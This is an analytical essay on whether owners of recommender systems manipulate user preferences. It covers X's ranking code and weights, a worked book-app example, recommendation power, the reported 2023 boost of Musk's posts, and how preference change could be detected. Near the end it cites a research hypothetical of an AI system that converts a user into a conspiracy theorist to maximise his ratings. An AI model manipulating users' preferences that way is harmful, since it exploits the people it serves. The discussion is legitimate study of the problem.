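# Can the owners of recommender systems manipulate what users prefer? The ethics of deliberate ranking

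## How a recommender orders items and where an owner can intervene

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting how the user will respond to each. Such systems fill YouTube's home page, the feeds of X and TikTok, and the product listings of online shops. The owner, meaning the company or person controlling the system, decides what it is built to achieve. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020) wrote in *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges* that recommenders "shape user preferences and guide choices". If this is right, an owner who moves certain items up the list for private reasons may be able to change what people want, as well as what they see. Can owners do this, would it count as manipulation, and what would make it wrong?

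The case against owners rests on five premises:

1. Owners raise or lower items on purpose, for reasons of their own.
2. Ranking changes people, including what they want, and not only what they click on or buy.
3. This influence fits a defensible account of manipulation.
4. A company can have whatever intention manipulation requires.
5. Steering people in this way is wrong, at least when the owner has no good defence.

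The charge of manipulation fails if ranking doesn't change users' preferences, or if the owner didn't intend the change. Ranking might shift sales but leave everyone's tastes alone. The owner may then have given customers a worse service, or treated rival sellers unfairly, without manipulating anybody's preferences. Or tastes might change, but only because an algorithm found a profitable pattern that nobody at the company had noticed. Whether either case applies depends on how the ranking works.

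### From catalogue to screen

The largest platforms hold hundreds of millions of items, too many for a single model to score each time somebody opens the app. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, explain that because of this constraint, one part of the system usually retrieves a small set of candidates and another ranks them. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, follows a fuller description that adds moderation before retrieval and re-ranking at the end. Ranking has two parts, prediction and combination, and the difference between them matters a good deal for what an owner can be said to have chosen.

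X, formerly Twitter, offers the most detailed example because the company has published parts of its code several times since 2023. The versions differ, so a number from one release may not apply to the next.

A recommender first removes items that break the platform's rules and items the user has already seen. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traced the 2025 version of X's code component by component, found that before scoring, the code also removes posts older than 48 hours. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the code X released in August 2026, describes stricter rules for strangers' posts than for posts by accounts the viewer follows, so the same post can reach its author's followers but be hidden from everyone else.

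Retrieval then gathers candidates, about 1,700 posts per request in the 2025 code. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from about 35 other sources that search for likely matches. An item that retrieval misses never gets a score, and no later step can add it back.

Next, a trained model predicts how the user would respond to each candidate, based on properties of the user, the item and the context (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*). The response might be a click, a purchase, a reply or a complaint. X's August 2026 model makes about sixty such predictions for every post.

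The system then combines the predictions into one number, the ranking score. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write X's version as a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability that a viewer will respond in a particular way, and each w is the weight given to that response. The weights multiply these probabilities, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report on the August code, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for reporting the post. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 2% chance of replying and a 0.005% chance of reporting it (the percentages are invented), the like contributes 0.05, the reply 0.10 and the report about −0.012, for a score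 of roughly 0.138. The penalty for a report affects the score less than its size suggests because reports are, on average, more than a thousand times less probable than likes, according to X's note in the code.

Some formulas also include terms that do not predict the user's behaviour. Brown reproduces a simplified example that subtracts points according to how likely an item is to be clickbait or low-quality news. Someone at the platform has to decide whether to penalise clickbait and by how much.

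The last stage adjusts the ranking. In X's August 2026 code, an author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a minimum of 25%, so that one busy account cannot fill the screen. Another routine spreads similar posts apart. The system then selects 50 posts, runs a final visibility check and shows 35.

### The owner's levers

Deliberate prioritising means ranking particular items, or kinds of item, higher or lower because the owner wants users to see them more or less. An owner can do this at nearly every step of the recommendation process.

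An owner can intervene most broadly by changing the target, the outcome the system optimizes for. Milano and colleagues point out that "finding good items" is too vague to program, so a shop may define a good recommendation as one that ends in a purchase, while a news site may use clicks as a stand-in for relevance. Around 2011–2012 YouTube moved from clicks to watch time and session length. Gamba and colleagues report two explanations, that clicks had rewarded misleading thumbnails and that longer sessions meant more advertising. Both can be true, but they differ on whose interests the change served. Changing the target can raise one whole class of videos above another without singling out any particular video. Stray and colleagues accordingly credit the people who define metrics with "considerable influence" over what a recommender does.

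Owners can also change the weights, which set how much each user reaction counts in the ranking. Li and Gao distinguish estimating a user's reaction, which is a forecasting task, from setting the worth of each reaction, which is "a judgment made by the platform". Engineers can revise that judgment without retraining anything. Bekavac and Mayer found thirty weights in X's 2025 release, all set to zero because X kept the working values outside the published code. After the 2023 release, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* observed that platforms change these values often. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X moved the weight for "not interested" in steps from −43.2 to −55.72 between August and December 2026. The weight for a like also increased, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the "not interested" penalty fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to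 about 79 times.

A large change in a weight can also have little effect on the order of posts. X's published weight for a reply fell from 13.5 in 2023 to 5 in August 2026. Li and Gao tested the newer weights in a simulation built on posts about the 2024 US election, and the new order of posts had a rank correlation of 0.995 with the old one, where 1 would mean an identical order. The size of a weight change therefore doesn't reliably show how much power an owner has over a feed.

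Owners can use weights to serve commercial aims directly. *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a shopping recommender with adjustable weights for predicted clicks, predicted purchases and price, and another for sales value at the re-ranking stage. The price and sales-value weights default to zero. Raising either would presumably favour more expensive goods across the catalogue, without anyone choosing individual products.

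Multiplying the scores of chosen items is a blunter intervention. The multiplier is applied after the forecast, so it overrides the system's best estimate of what the user would respond to. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the account that posted it. The 2023 code also boosted authors who paid for a blue checkmark, multiplying their scores by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. Not every such intervention benefits the owner financially. The August 2026 code can also lift a little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, which gives newcomers a chance to find readers.

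Owners can also intervene earlier, at retrieval, by adding an extra route for one kind of content. TikTok did this for one content category. According to *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), engagement with that category rose by about 4.1%, while overall engagement rose by about 0.01%. The effect would have been hard to notice from the platform's totals alone.

Items in reserved slots bypass the ranking score. X's August code puts account suggestions at slot 6 and a survey, when there is one, at slot 12. The software inserts advertisements after ranking and may reorder ordinary posts so that each advertisement appears next to suitable ones.

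Recommenders use two kinds of labels. Internal labels help the system sort items. For example, X's 2025 code can filter out posts that Grok, the company's language model, has marked as spam. The release doesn't define spam, so what counts as spam depends on the model. Visible labels, such as "sponsored", inform the user. In 2023 the blue checkmark served both purposes. Readers saw it beside the author's name, and the ranking code used it to rank the author's posts higher.

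An owner's choice of default determines how many people its other interventions reach. X users see the ranked "For You" timeline when they open the app, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. If X put the same ranking in an optional tab, it would affect only the users who chose to open that tab.

### The book app

In an invented example, a company runs an app that recommends books, some of which it publishes. Two books compete for the top of a reader's list. The chance of a sale is 0.30 if the reader sees book A, from an outside publisher, and 0.24 if the reader sees book B, the company's own title. Sixty per cent of readers look at the first slot and 20% at the second. The app ranks by predicted chance of sale, so A goes first.

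Now the owner multiplies the score of its own titles by 1.5. B's score rises to 0.36 and B takes the first slot.

| | No boost | Boost of 1.5 for B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score of A | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ranking score of B | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| First slot | A | B |
| Expected sales of A per reader | 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 | 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 |
| Expected sales of B per reader | 0.20 × 0.24 = 0.048 | 0.60 × 0.24 = 0.144 |
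| Expected sales in total | 0.228 | 0.204 |

B's sales triple and A's fall by two thirds. The app now sells 204 books per thousand readers, down from 228. The boost changes B's score, but a reader who sees B still has a 0.24 chance of buying it. On these figures, B sells more because more readers see it, not because any reader wants it more than before. The figures don't show whether weeks of such lists would eventually raise the 0.24, and the second premise depends on something like that happening.

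An owner may accept fewer sales in exchange for more profit. Suppose the app earns $2 on each copy of A and $3 on each copy of B. Boosting B then raises profit per thousand readers from $504 to $552. The multiplier of 1.5 equals the ratio of the two margins, so the boosted list is the one the owner would get by ranking on expected profit. Any multiplier above 1.25 would put B first, and a multiplier of 10 would produce no more sales than 1.5.

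The owner could get the same result by reserving the first slot for its own titles or by giving profit margin a weight in the score. These choices look different in the code, so a rule that banned only multipliers would not cover them.

Four variants of the case keep the books and the numbers fixed and change the rest.

- **(a) A hidden boost for profit.** The owner applies the 1.5 multiplier because its own titles earn more. Readers see an ordinary list headed "Recommended for you".
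- **(b) The same boost, labelled.** A line beside B tells readers that the app published the book and places its own titles higher.
- **(c) A hidden boost for the reader's good.** The owner applies the same multiplier, and keeps it just as quiet, but does so because it thinks B is the kind of book that benefits people who read it.
- **(d) No boost, but learned favour.** The owner tells the algorithm to maximise each reader's spending over a year. B opens a long series, and in past data readers who started it came back for the sequels. The algorithm therefore puts B first, and nobody at the company chose that or knows about it.

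B is in the first slot in all four variants. If the label in (b) does not put buyers off, the expected sales of A and B are also the same in each. Any moral difference between the variants must therefore come from what readers could know, why the owner acted, or whether anyone acted at all.

Variant (d) is a case of learned steering, in which an algorithm comes to influence users by optimising a target, without anyone having chosen that influence. In a working system it can be hard to tell from (a). Bekavac and Mayer found that by 2025 X no longer used its old multipliers for paying authors, but its ranking model still received each author's checkmark status as an input. The release doesn't show how much this input affects the ranking. Paying authors might still rank higher because readers respond to them more, or they might gain nothing. The code could be the same whether the owner hoped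 for the old result or had never thought about it.

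## When an owner prioritises items on purpose

X's 2023 multiplier for authors who paid is a clear case of deliberate prioritising. The 2025 model only took the checkmark as an input, which may not count as deliberate prioritising. The first premise of the case against owners covers only deliberate prioritising, so it may not apply to the 2025 model.

Deliberate prioritising has three parts. The owner picks out certain items, or a kind of item, by some feature such as the author, publisher or price. It changes the system so that those items appear higher or lower than they otherwise would. It does this because it wants people to see those items more often or less often. A fairly simple test for this last part is whether the owner would still want the change if it learned that the change had no effect on how many people saw the items. An app that boosts its own books would not, since the boost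 would have no point. An app that shortened its loading time, and happened to favour books with small cover images as a result, would still want the faster version.

### What falls outside the definition

Learned steering doesn't count as deliberate prioritisation because nobody at the company picked the items. It can still look like favouritism to outsiders, since recommenders favour some items even when their owners mean well. Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani (2023), in *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms*, separate biases that come from a system's design and data from strategic self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own products. Popularity bias comes from design and data. A recommender that compares listeners' histories has more data on well-known songs, so it recommends them more often, which leads people to play them more and gives it still more data on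 them. A new song has no listening history and may never find an audience. Ormosi and Savani (2022), in *The impact of recommender systems on competition between music companies*, cite a Spotify estimate that nobody ever plays about 20% of its songs. A small label with songs in that 20% might suspect Spotify of burying them on purpose, even if it had not.

Regulators can also object to learned effects. The European Commission's November 2026 announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, concerns the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender. On its face, the charge does not require proof that anyone at TikTok chose particular videos.

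It is harder to say whether an owner who chooses a general target, such as viewing time, is prioritising items on purpose. Every target favours some items over others. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, adds that people who post learn from engagement ranking which messages spread, and this gradually changes what there is to rank. An owner may foresee these effects without wanting them, or may choose a target because of the items it promotes or demotes. For example, YouTube's engineers would have made the same change from clicks to watch time whether the company wanted to demote videos with misleading thumbnails or only wanted longer sessions and more advertising. The demotion would be deliberate in the first case and a by-product of a general target in the second.

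A platform that removes a post usually says that the post broke a rule, and the author can read the rule and dispute the decision. If the owner only lowers a post in the ranking, the post stays up, its author has broken no rule, and nobody has to tell the author anything. However, a ranking multiplier close to zero hides a post about as well as deleting it would.

### Recommendation power

How much an owner can achieve by reordering a list depends on the owner's position in the market. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) combines two kinds of control that lawyers and economists had already described. Information power comes from selecting and ordering the options that people see. A newspaper's book critic has this power, even though publishers can sell books without her. Intermediation power comes from standing between the two sides of a market, especially where sellers depend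 on the platform to reach buyers. A country's only parcel carrier has this second power, even though it doesn't suggest what anyone should order. Franck and Peitz use "recommendation power" for the position of a platform that has both and steers users' choices by allocating visibility that sellers need.

By this measure, the book app has recommendation power only if outside publishers need it. If most readers also browse in shops and on other sites, the publisher of book A loses little when the app moves A to second place. But if nearly everybody buys books through the app, that move may determine whether A finds any readers.

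One objection is that every list has to put something first, so an owner who "raises" an item has no neutral order to depart from. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, accept part of this. They argue that an unfiltered catalogue would be useless to most people, and that selection and ordering are part of the service. Their taxonomy therefore measures departures from the independent-advice benchmark, which is roughly the ranking that an adviser with no stake in the outcome would give.

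Even that adviser has choices to make. Franck and Peitz illustrate this with a simple score:

s = v − αp

Here v is the platform's estimate of an offer's monetary value to the user, p is the price, and α sets how strongly the price counts. The platform ranks by estimated value alone when α = 0, and by what the user gains after paying, which economists call consumer surplus, when α = 1.

A platform might also give some weight to sellers. Let λ be the weight on the user's gain and 1 − λ the weight on the seller's, and let c be the cost of supplying one more unit. The score becomes

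λ(v − p) + (1 − λ)(p − c)

If c is the same for every offer, this produces the same order as the simpler score with α = 2 − 1/λ. Full weight on users (λ = 1) gives α = 1. Equal weights (λ = 1/2) give α = 0, because the price only moves money from one side to the other and so doesn't affect the order. When λ is below 1/2, α is negative and a higher price moves an offer up the list.

Suppose two books cost the same to supply. A reader would value one at $18 and the other at $20, and they sell for $10 and $14. The reader gains $8 from the cheaper book and $6 from the more expensive one, so an adviser who cared only about the reader would put the cheaper book first. But the more expensive book earns its seller $4 more, so a platform that also counted sellers' gains would put it first if readers got less than two thirds of the weight. A platform that gave readers 60% of the weight and sellers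 40% would do this even if it earned nothing extra itself. A ranking can therefore depart from the reader's interest even when the owner has no stake in the result.

### Fifteen reasons to depart from independent advice

Usually the owner does have something at stake. Franck and Peitz list fifteen objectives that can pull a ranking away from the benchmark.

| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Direct commercial and data objectives | Third-party transaction monetisation; own-offer monetisation; end-user surplus extraction; sponsored recommendation; advertising inventory generation; preference learning |
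| Indirect and strategic objectives | Engagement and retention; perception shaping; operational demand steering; ecosystem dependence; preserving the gateway |
| Influence, welfare and integrity | Third-party persuasion; ideological and social influence; welfare and public interest; platform integrity and safety |

Own-offer monetisation is the motive in variant (a) of the book app, where the company boosts titles it publishes. Music streaming services could have a similar motive. Ormosi and Savani noted in 2022 that Warner had a stake in Deezer and that Sony and Universal had stakes in Spotify, so each service had some reason to favour its part-owners' songs, but they did not show that either one did. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2026), the French competition authority has also warned about what platforms might do, cautioning them against giving more visibility to especially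 profitable content or to content they have made entirely with generative AI.

There is a decent argument that such conflicts are rare. Ormosi and Savani point out that satisfied listeners stay longer and so bring in more subscription and advertising money, which means a service that chases revenue will mostly try to please its users. The service's interests differ from the listener's when one song would please the listener slightly more and another would earn the service more. A listener who gets the second song may never notice, because it is nearly as good.

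In sponsored recommendation, someone pays for an item's position, though not necessarily through a fee. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (Gao and Ma, 2026) gives profit-sharing with the seller as one reason a platform might recommend a product regardless of its quality. Selling positions also gives the owner a reason to make the unpaid results worse, because sellers will then pay more for a sponsored position. Franck and Peitz count this among the ways a platform can exploit its position in the market.

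Franck and Peitz group perception shaping with objectives aimed at future value because it benefits the owner later. The book app might show new readers its most impressive titles during their first month, so that they think well of the catalogue when their subscription is due for renewal. The owner would want to change what readers believe about the app, but might not want to change anything else about them.

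The last group contains the objectives most closely related to manipulation. In third-party persuasion, an outsider such as a government or a campaign wants to change users' opinions, and the platform's ranking helps it do so. In ideological and social influence, the owner wants to spread its own views. The group also includes public welfare and platform safety, so wanting to influence people is not by itself a reason to criticise an owner. Variant (c), in which the app quietly boosts a book because it thinks the book is good for readers, also belongs here.

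Only some of these objectives require a change in users' preferences. An owner can sell more of its own books while every reader's tastes stay the same, but it cannot get people to adopt its politics without changing what they prefer. So evidence that a platform boosted its own products supports the first premise but, on its own, gives little reason to think the platform meant to change anyone's preferences.

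Most of the harm that competition economists worry about also doesn't require users' preferences to change. Franck and Peitz sort this harm into foreclosure and exploitation. Foreclosure means weakening rivals, either by drawing demand away from sellers whose competition constrains the favoured offer or by making other routes to customers less viable, for instance by demoting sellers who offer better terms elsewhere. Exploitation means extracting more from users or sellers, for instance by steering users to offers that earn the platform more. Franck and Peitz also argue that self-preferencing is neither necessary nor sufficient to identify the harm, since a platform can produce similar effects without favouring anything it owns.

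### Documented cases

The most detailed report of an owner boosting a single account comes from Twitter, now X, in February 2023. On the night of the Super Bowl, a post by President Joe Biden drew nearly 29 million impressions. One by Elon Musk, who had bought the company a few months earlier, drew just over 9.1 million before he deleted it. According to *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, a report in the newsletter Platformer based on interviews and internal documents, Musk flew back to California that night to demand answers, and managers told engineers they would lose their jobs if they did not fix the problem. About 80 people worked on it.

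Platformer reported that by Monday afternoon the company had deployed code that let Musk's posts skip the filters that normally select what people see and the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed. The code also multiplied his posts' scores by 1,000, so a post that would have scored 0.001 would overtake everything that scored less than 1. Staff called this a "power user multiplier", although it applied only to Musk. The company did not announce the change, but people who opened the app on Monday would easily have noticed a dozen or more of Musk's posts and replies. When Platformer published its story on Tuesday, it said the company had since lowered the factor but not removed the boost.

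Musk denied it. *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'* (Mollman, 2023), published in Fortune, reports that he called the article "bogus", blamed a former employee with a grudge, and said a review of his likes and views over six months showed no abnormal boost. But he acknowledged a bug that had briefly given replies the same prominence as ordinary posts. The two reporters called his account of their source "completely false" and stood by the story.

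Outside data support part of it. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) compared impressions on Musk's posts with their level in the first week of February. From 13 to 16 February, the running average rose to four standard deviations above that level, while Biden's account showed no such jump. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), an audit that happened to be under way at the time, counted how many of each author's posts appeared in users' ranked timelines and subtracted the number in their chronological ones. Musk's account was the most amplified by a wide margin.

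Both results are consistent with either a multiplier or the bug that Musk described. A fault that promoted replies would also have lifted an account that replied often and done little for one that seldom replied. The figures make it hard to believe that nothing unusual happened to Musk's reach, but the claim that engineers wrote the boost for him alone rests on Platformer's sources and documents.

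The impression data also bear on the next premise. Musk's posts collected more likes and replies during those days, but each view was no more likely to lead to one. The boost in the book app follows the same pattern in theory. A few days of forced exposure apparently did not make people like Musk's posts any better, though that is a short time to look for such a change.

The commercial cases are less dramatic and mostly less disputed. Zhang (2026) recounts in *The Limits of Recommender Systems* that when eBay changed the layout of its product pages in 2011, it began to prominently display the lowest-priced offer from any top-rated seller. The company reserved this place for a kind of offer rather than a particular seller. Anyone could see it, and buyers had good reason to welcome it.

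Pinduoduo, a Chinese shopping platform, reportedly gave products extra weight in search and recommendations during its 2024 midyear sale if their sellers cut prices. In Franck and Peitz's score, this amounts to raising α. Shoppers gain if prices fall, but Zhang's model of a platform that ranks by quality and price shows a drawback. With prices held fixed, extra weight on price moves better sellers down the ranking, because they charge at least as much as the others. Extra weight on quality can also lower prices, because buyers find better offers as they search and become more willing to keep looking, so sellers have to compete harder to stop them. A platform can therefore encourage low prices without ranking expensive sellers lower for their prices. China's pricing rules of 2025 bar platforms from using lower search rankings to force price cuts.

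Google and Amazon have both favoured businesses that use their own services. Until shortly before 2022, Google's mobile search tended to recommend pages stored on Google's servers in a format called AMP. Google said it could be sure of the speed and quality of those pages. Ormosi and Savani suggest that Google may also have wanted to keep people using its own services. They raise a similar question about Amazon, whose rankings favour outside sellers who pay it to store and ship their goods. According to Zhang, Amazon says that its search rankings take delivery speed and return rates into account. Goods from Amazon's own warehouses may well arrive sooner, but they also earn Amazon a fee.

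Pinduoduo, Google and Amazon had a reason to let suppliers know about the preference, because sellers will not cut prices for extra visibility, or move their stock to Amazon's warehouses, unless they have some idea that it will help them. These schemes work just as well if shoppers and readers don't know about them. Musk's boost, as Platformer described it, required nothing from anyone outside the company, so it gave him no reason to tell anybody. A practice that suppliers know about can therefore still count as hidden if users don't know about it, and users' knowledge is what matters for a charge of manipulating them.

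These cases and the multipliers in X's published code show that owners raise chosen items on purpose. The premise's further claim, that they do it "for reasons of their own", is much harder to establish.

### From the lever to the motive

An investigator who starts from what users see on screen has to work out which control put an item there before asking why anyone set it, and even that first step is difficult. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports a common criticism of audits, that an algorithm may simply reflect what it has learned about users' preferences. Unless the auditor accounts for how users behave, an item's high position doesn't prove that the owner prioritised it on purpose.

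Even an auditor with access to the system can miss why it recommended an item. Suppose book B can reach the ranking stage by two routes, one for new releases and one for books that similar readers bought. If the auditor switches off either route alone, B stays on the list, so neither route seems to matter, although B would disappear without both. Ren (2026), in *FunnelAudit*, tested how common this is in recommenders with nine retrieval routes, using 258,809 cases from three sets of real user data. Any control could count as responsible for the outcome in only about 4% to 16% of cases. Of the pairs of case and responsible control, between 92.55% and 99.64% were found only when Ren changed other controls at the same time.

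The owner may also have removed the multiplier by the time anyone checks. Ormosi and Savani describe a platform that ranks its own products higher for a short period and then stops, after which user feedback preserves the advantage. This could happen in the book app. While the boost lasts, B outsells A by 144 copies to 60 per thousand readers. Suppose the owner then deletes the multiplier. If the app estimates demand from raw sales, without allowing for which book had the better slot, it will rate B well above A and keep it in first place. An auditor who arrives a month later will find no multiplier, only a model that favours B because of past data, much as in variant (d). A more careful app would correct for the slots, recover the original chances of 0.30 and 0.24, and put A back in first place.

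Suppose the auditor arrives in time and finds the multiplier of 1.5 in the code for book B, a politician's memoir. The company may have boosted the book because readers who finish it tend to rate it highly, which the sales forecast leaves out, or because the company earns $3 on each copy and only $2 on each copy of A. Or the company's owner may want the politician to win. The code, the list and the sales figures are the same in all three cases, so the auditor can't infer the reason from them. Franck and Peitz call this an inferential gap between design levers and objectives, and relate it to counterfactuals, incentives and effects.

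Incentives are the easiest of these to observe, but also the easiest to read too much into. Even if the boost is profitable, the company may have made it for another reason. It is more informative to ask what would make the owner drop the boost, because the answer depends on why the owner made it. An owner who cared about profit would drop it if the profit on B fell to $2 a copy. An owner who cared about quality would drop it if readers' ratings collapsed. An owner who backed the politician would keep it in both cases, but might drop it the day after the election. A company's record of changing its multipliers can therefore be better evidence of its aims than any one version of the code.

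Effects are a poor guide to motive, and even they are open to dispute. Franck and Peitz distinguish a comparison that holds prices and sellers fixed from one that lets them adjust to a different ranking rule, and the two can lead to different conclusions about whether a practice helped or hurt consumers. In Pinduoduo's case, a shopper on the first day of the sale sees cheaper and perhaps worse goods near the top. After a month, some sellers have cut prices to regain their places and others may have left. Someone who judged the platform's intentions by the outcome would have to decide which outcome to use.

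The remaining evidence is what people inside the company wrote and said. The Musk case is unusual because staff talked, but their accounts support more than one explanation. Platformer reported internal estimates that Musk's posts were appearing only about half as often as some engineers thought they should. This suggests the engineers were repairing a fault, and an internal message described the work as debugging. But a repair would have returned his posts to their expected level, and a factor of 1,000 goes far beyond that. Zoë Schiffer, one of the two reporters, said on a podcast that Musk's main concern since December had been his declining popularity. The engineers were afraid of being fired. Whether Musk's reasons or the engineers' count as the company's is a question about corporate intention.

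Criminal investigators can look for records that reporters and auditors never see. In May 2026 the Paris prosecutor opened a judicial investigation into X over alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). This put investigating judges in charge of the case. The allegations are separate from the 2023 boost.

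Even with good records, a boost may not be traceable to a single motive, because an owner can have two reasons for it, each sufficient without the other. If the book app's owner wants both the extra dollar and the politician's victory, they will keep the boost if the profit margin falls, and also if the politician loses. Removing one reason at a time would then suggest that neither mattered, just as switching off one route at a time did with book B.

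## What it means to change a preference

We can know why an owner boosted a book without knowing how the boost affected readers. The second premise of the case against owners is that ranking changes what people want, but the book app tripled B's sales without changing what readers wanted. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants or values, and a ranking can have three other effects that look much like it.

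### Noticing, choosing, believing and wanting

Suppose B is a thriller, and the app puts it at the top of the list for Maya, who mostly buys history books. She may notice B when she would otherwise have scrolled past it. She may choose it because she needs something for the train and it is there. She may come to believe it is unusually good because the app lists it first under "Recommended for you". Or she may come to want thrillers more than she did before, and start looking for them in shops where the app has no influence.

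People's choices can change without their preferences changing. *Nudging for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) notes that voters with no strong preference between candidates tend to pick the one at the top of the ballot. A different order would have changed some of those votes without making anyone like a candidate more.

Beliefs are harder to separate from wants. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish conative mental states, which concern what the world ought to be like, from cognitive ones, which concern what it is like. Ashton and Franklin (2022) acknowledge in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that discussions of preference manipulation often cover beliefs too. The difference matters for Maya because beliefs can be false. If she wants B only because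 she thinks the app chose it for its quality, she may lose interest when she learns that the app earns an extra dollar on it, even though her wish for a good book hasn't changed.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, report a real case of this kind from their earlier research, in which correcting students' mistaken beliefs changed their educational preferences. They sort preferences into four layers: short-term wants, goals that serve as means to something else, identity, and values. Maya wanted B as a means to a good read, so learning a new fact could make her stop wanting it. A boost that left her craving another thriller tonight would have changed a short-term want, a much smaller change than altering what she thinks reading is for.

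The four effects can also lead to one another. People often value an option more after choosing it, and according to the psychology research that Kanwal and Tran review, this happens mostly when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. A boost might therefore lead Maya to notice B, buy it, like it, and then want more books of that kind. If so, ranking can change preferences, but it should work best on readers who had no firm tastes.

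### What a record of clicks leaves out

A standard assumption in the design of recommenders, set out in *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025), splits the chance of a click into two factors:

P(click) = P(relevant) × P(examined)

The chance that a user examines an item depends on its position. An item is "relevant", roughly, if the user would click on it after seeing it. The book app's sales follow the same pattern. B sells 144 copies per thousand readers from the first slot because 60% look there and 24% of those buy. But an analyst who saw only the sales figure could explain it equally well by 48% looking and 30% of those buying.

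*Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) explains that separating the factors typically requires data on the same item in two positions. Suppose B's sales from the first slot rise from 144 to 180 copies per thousand readers. Perhaps more readers now look at that slot (0.75 × 0.24 = 0.18), or those who see B like it more (0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18). Moving B to the second slot for some readers would show which explanation is right. B would still sell 48 copies per thousand there if only attention to the first slot had grown, but 60 if readers had come to like it more.

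Even this wouldn't show why they were keener. They might now think more highly of B or want more thrillers, and either would raise the same number.

Brown gives six explanations for why a user might stop scrolling and let a video play for twelve seconds. The user may enjoy such videos and want more of them, or may have found this one eye-catching but a waste of time. He may be watching something he hates, or not watching at all because his spouse has started talking to him. A recommender that receives only the twelve seconds will treat these cases alike. Brown takes this point from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that choices alone do not reveal preferences. Someone watching a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack.

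More data of the same kind won't necessarily help. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can infer both a person's preferences and their rationality from behaviour without making normative assumptions. Maya could have bought B because she loves thrillers and chose well, or she could love history and have chosen badly. Asking her would help, though people misreport their preferences and change their answers when a question is reworded.

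### Does the change last?

Removing the boost gives better evidence. The app could pick half its readers at random, boost thrillers for them for six months, then remove the boost and show everybody the same ranked lists. If the readers who had the boost keep buying more thrillers than the others, something about them has changed. If the gap closes at once, the boost probably affected only what they noticed and chose.

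The lists have to be the same because a recommender trained on boosted sales may keep thrillers near the top, as it did with B, even if no reader's tastes have changed. Ashton and Franklin describe the general difficulty of knowing, when an algorithm keeps learning, whether it has learned about its users, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that help it meet its target.

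A false belief can also persist after the app stops boosting thrillers. The app could check for this by telling some readers why it had shown them so many thrillers. If those readers then stopped buying thrillers, they had probably taken the high ranking as a sign of quality.

The test can also miss a real change that is temporary. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical man, Bob, who becomes a conspiracy theorist while an AI system shows him conspiracy content and returns to his old views when it stops. Bob does want different things while his views are changed. A want that fades after the boost ends may still have led the reader to spend money or time.

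### Would the reader endorse it?

People's tastes often change in ways they are happy with, so a lasting change isn't necessarily bad. Ashton and Franklin argue that only a user's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. For example, someone may like a film but wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and wish they didn't.

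One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out. A recipe app that gradually got this person to like mushrooms would cause a welcome shift. Bob's shift is unwelcome by his original standards, because he wants the system never to show him conspiracy content, even if he became a conspiracy theorist.

Some welcome influence may not change preferences. Brown recounts how the BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. She may have discovered a preference she already had. Brown cautions that users seldom know why a recommender shows them something and can draw false conclusions about themselves from what it shows.

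People also care how their preferences change, and Franklin and colleagues call these attitudes preference-change preferences. A reader who wishes she liked poetry might be glad of a poem in her list every morning but object to a hidden boost that a publisher had paid for, even if both gave her the same taste. In variant (c) of the book app, where the owner quietly boosts B for readers' good, a reader could welcome the new taste and still resent the method.

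The hardest problem with the endorsement test is deciding when to ask the user. In Carroll and colleagues' example, once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he wants the system to keep showing him conspiracies. He rates the first such item at −100 and each later one at +100, so his ratings total +100 after three items. A system that maximised this total would convert him, and he would approve afterwards.

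Philosophers have raised the same objection to nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people approve of it "as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses cases where people approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) adds that for some life-changing decisions the criterion gives no single answer, because people might be happy whichever way they chose.

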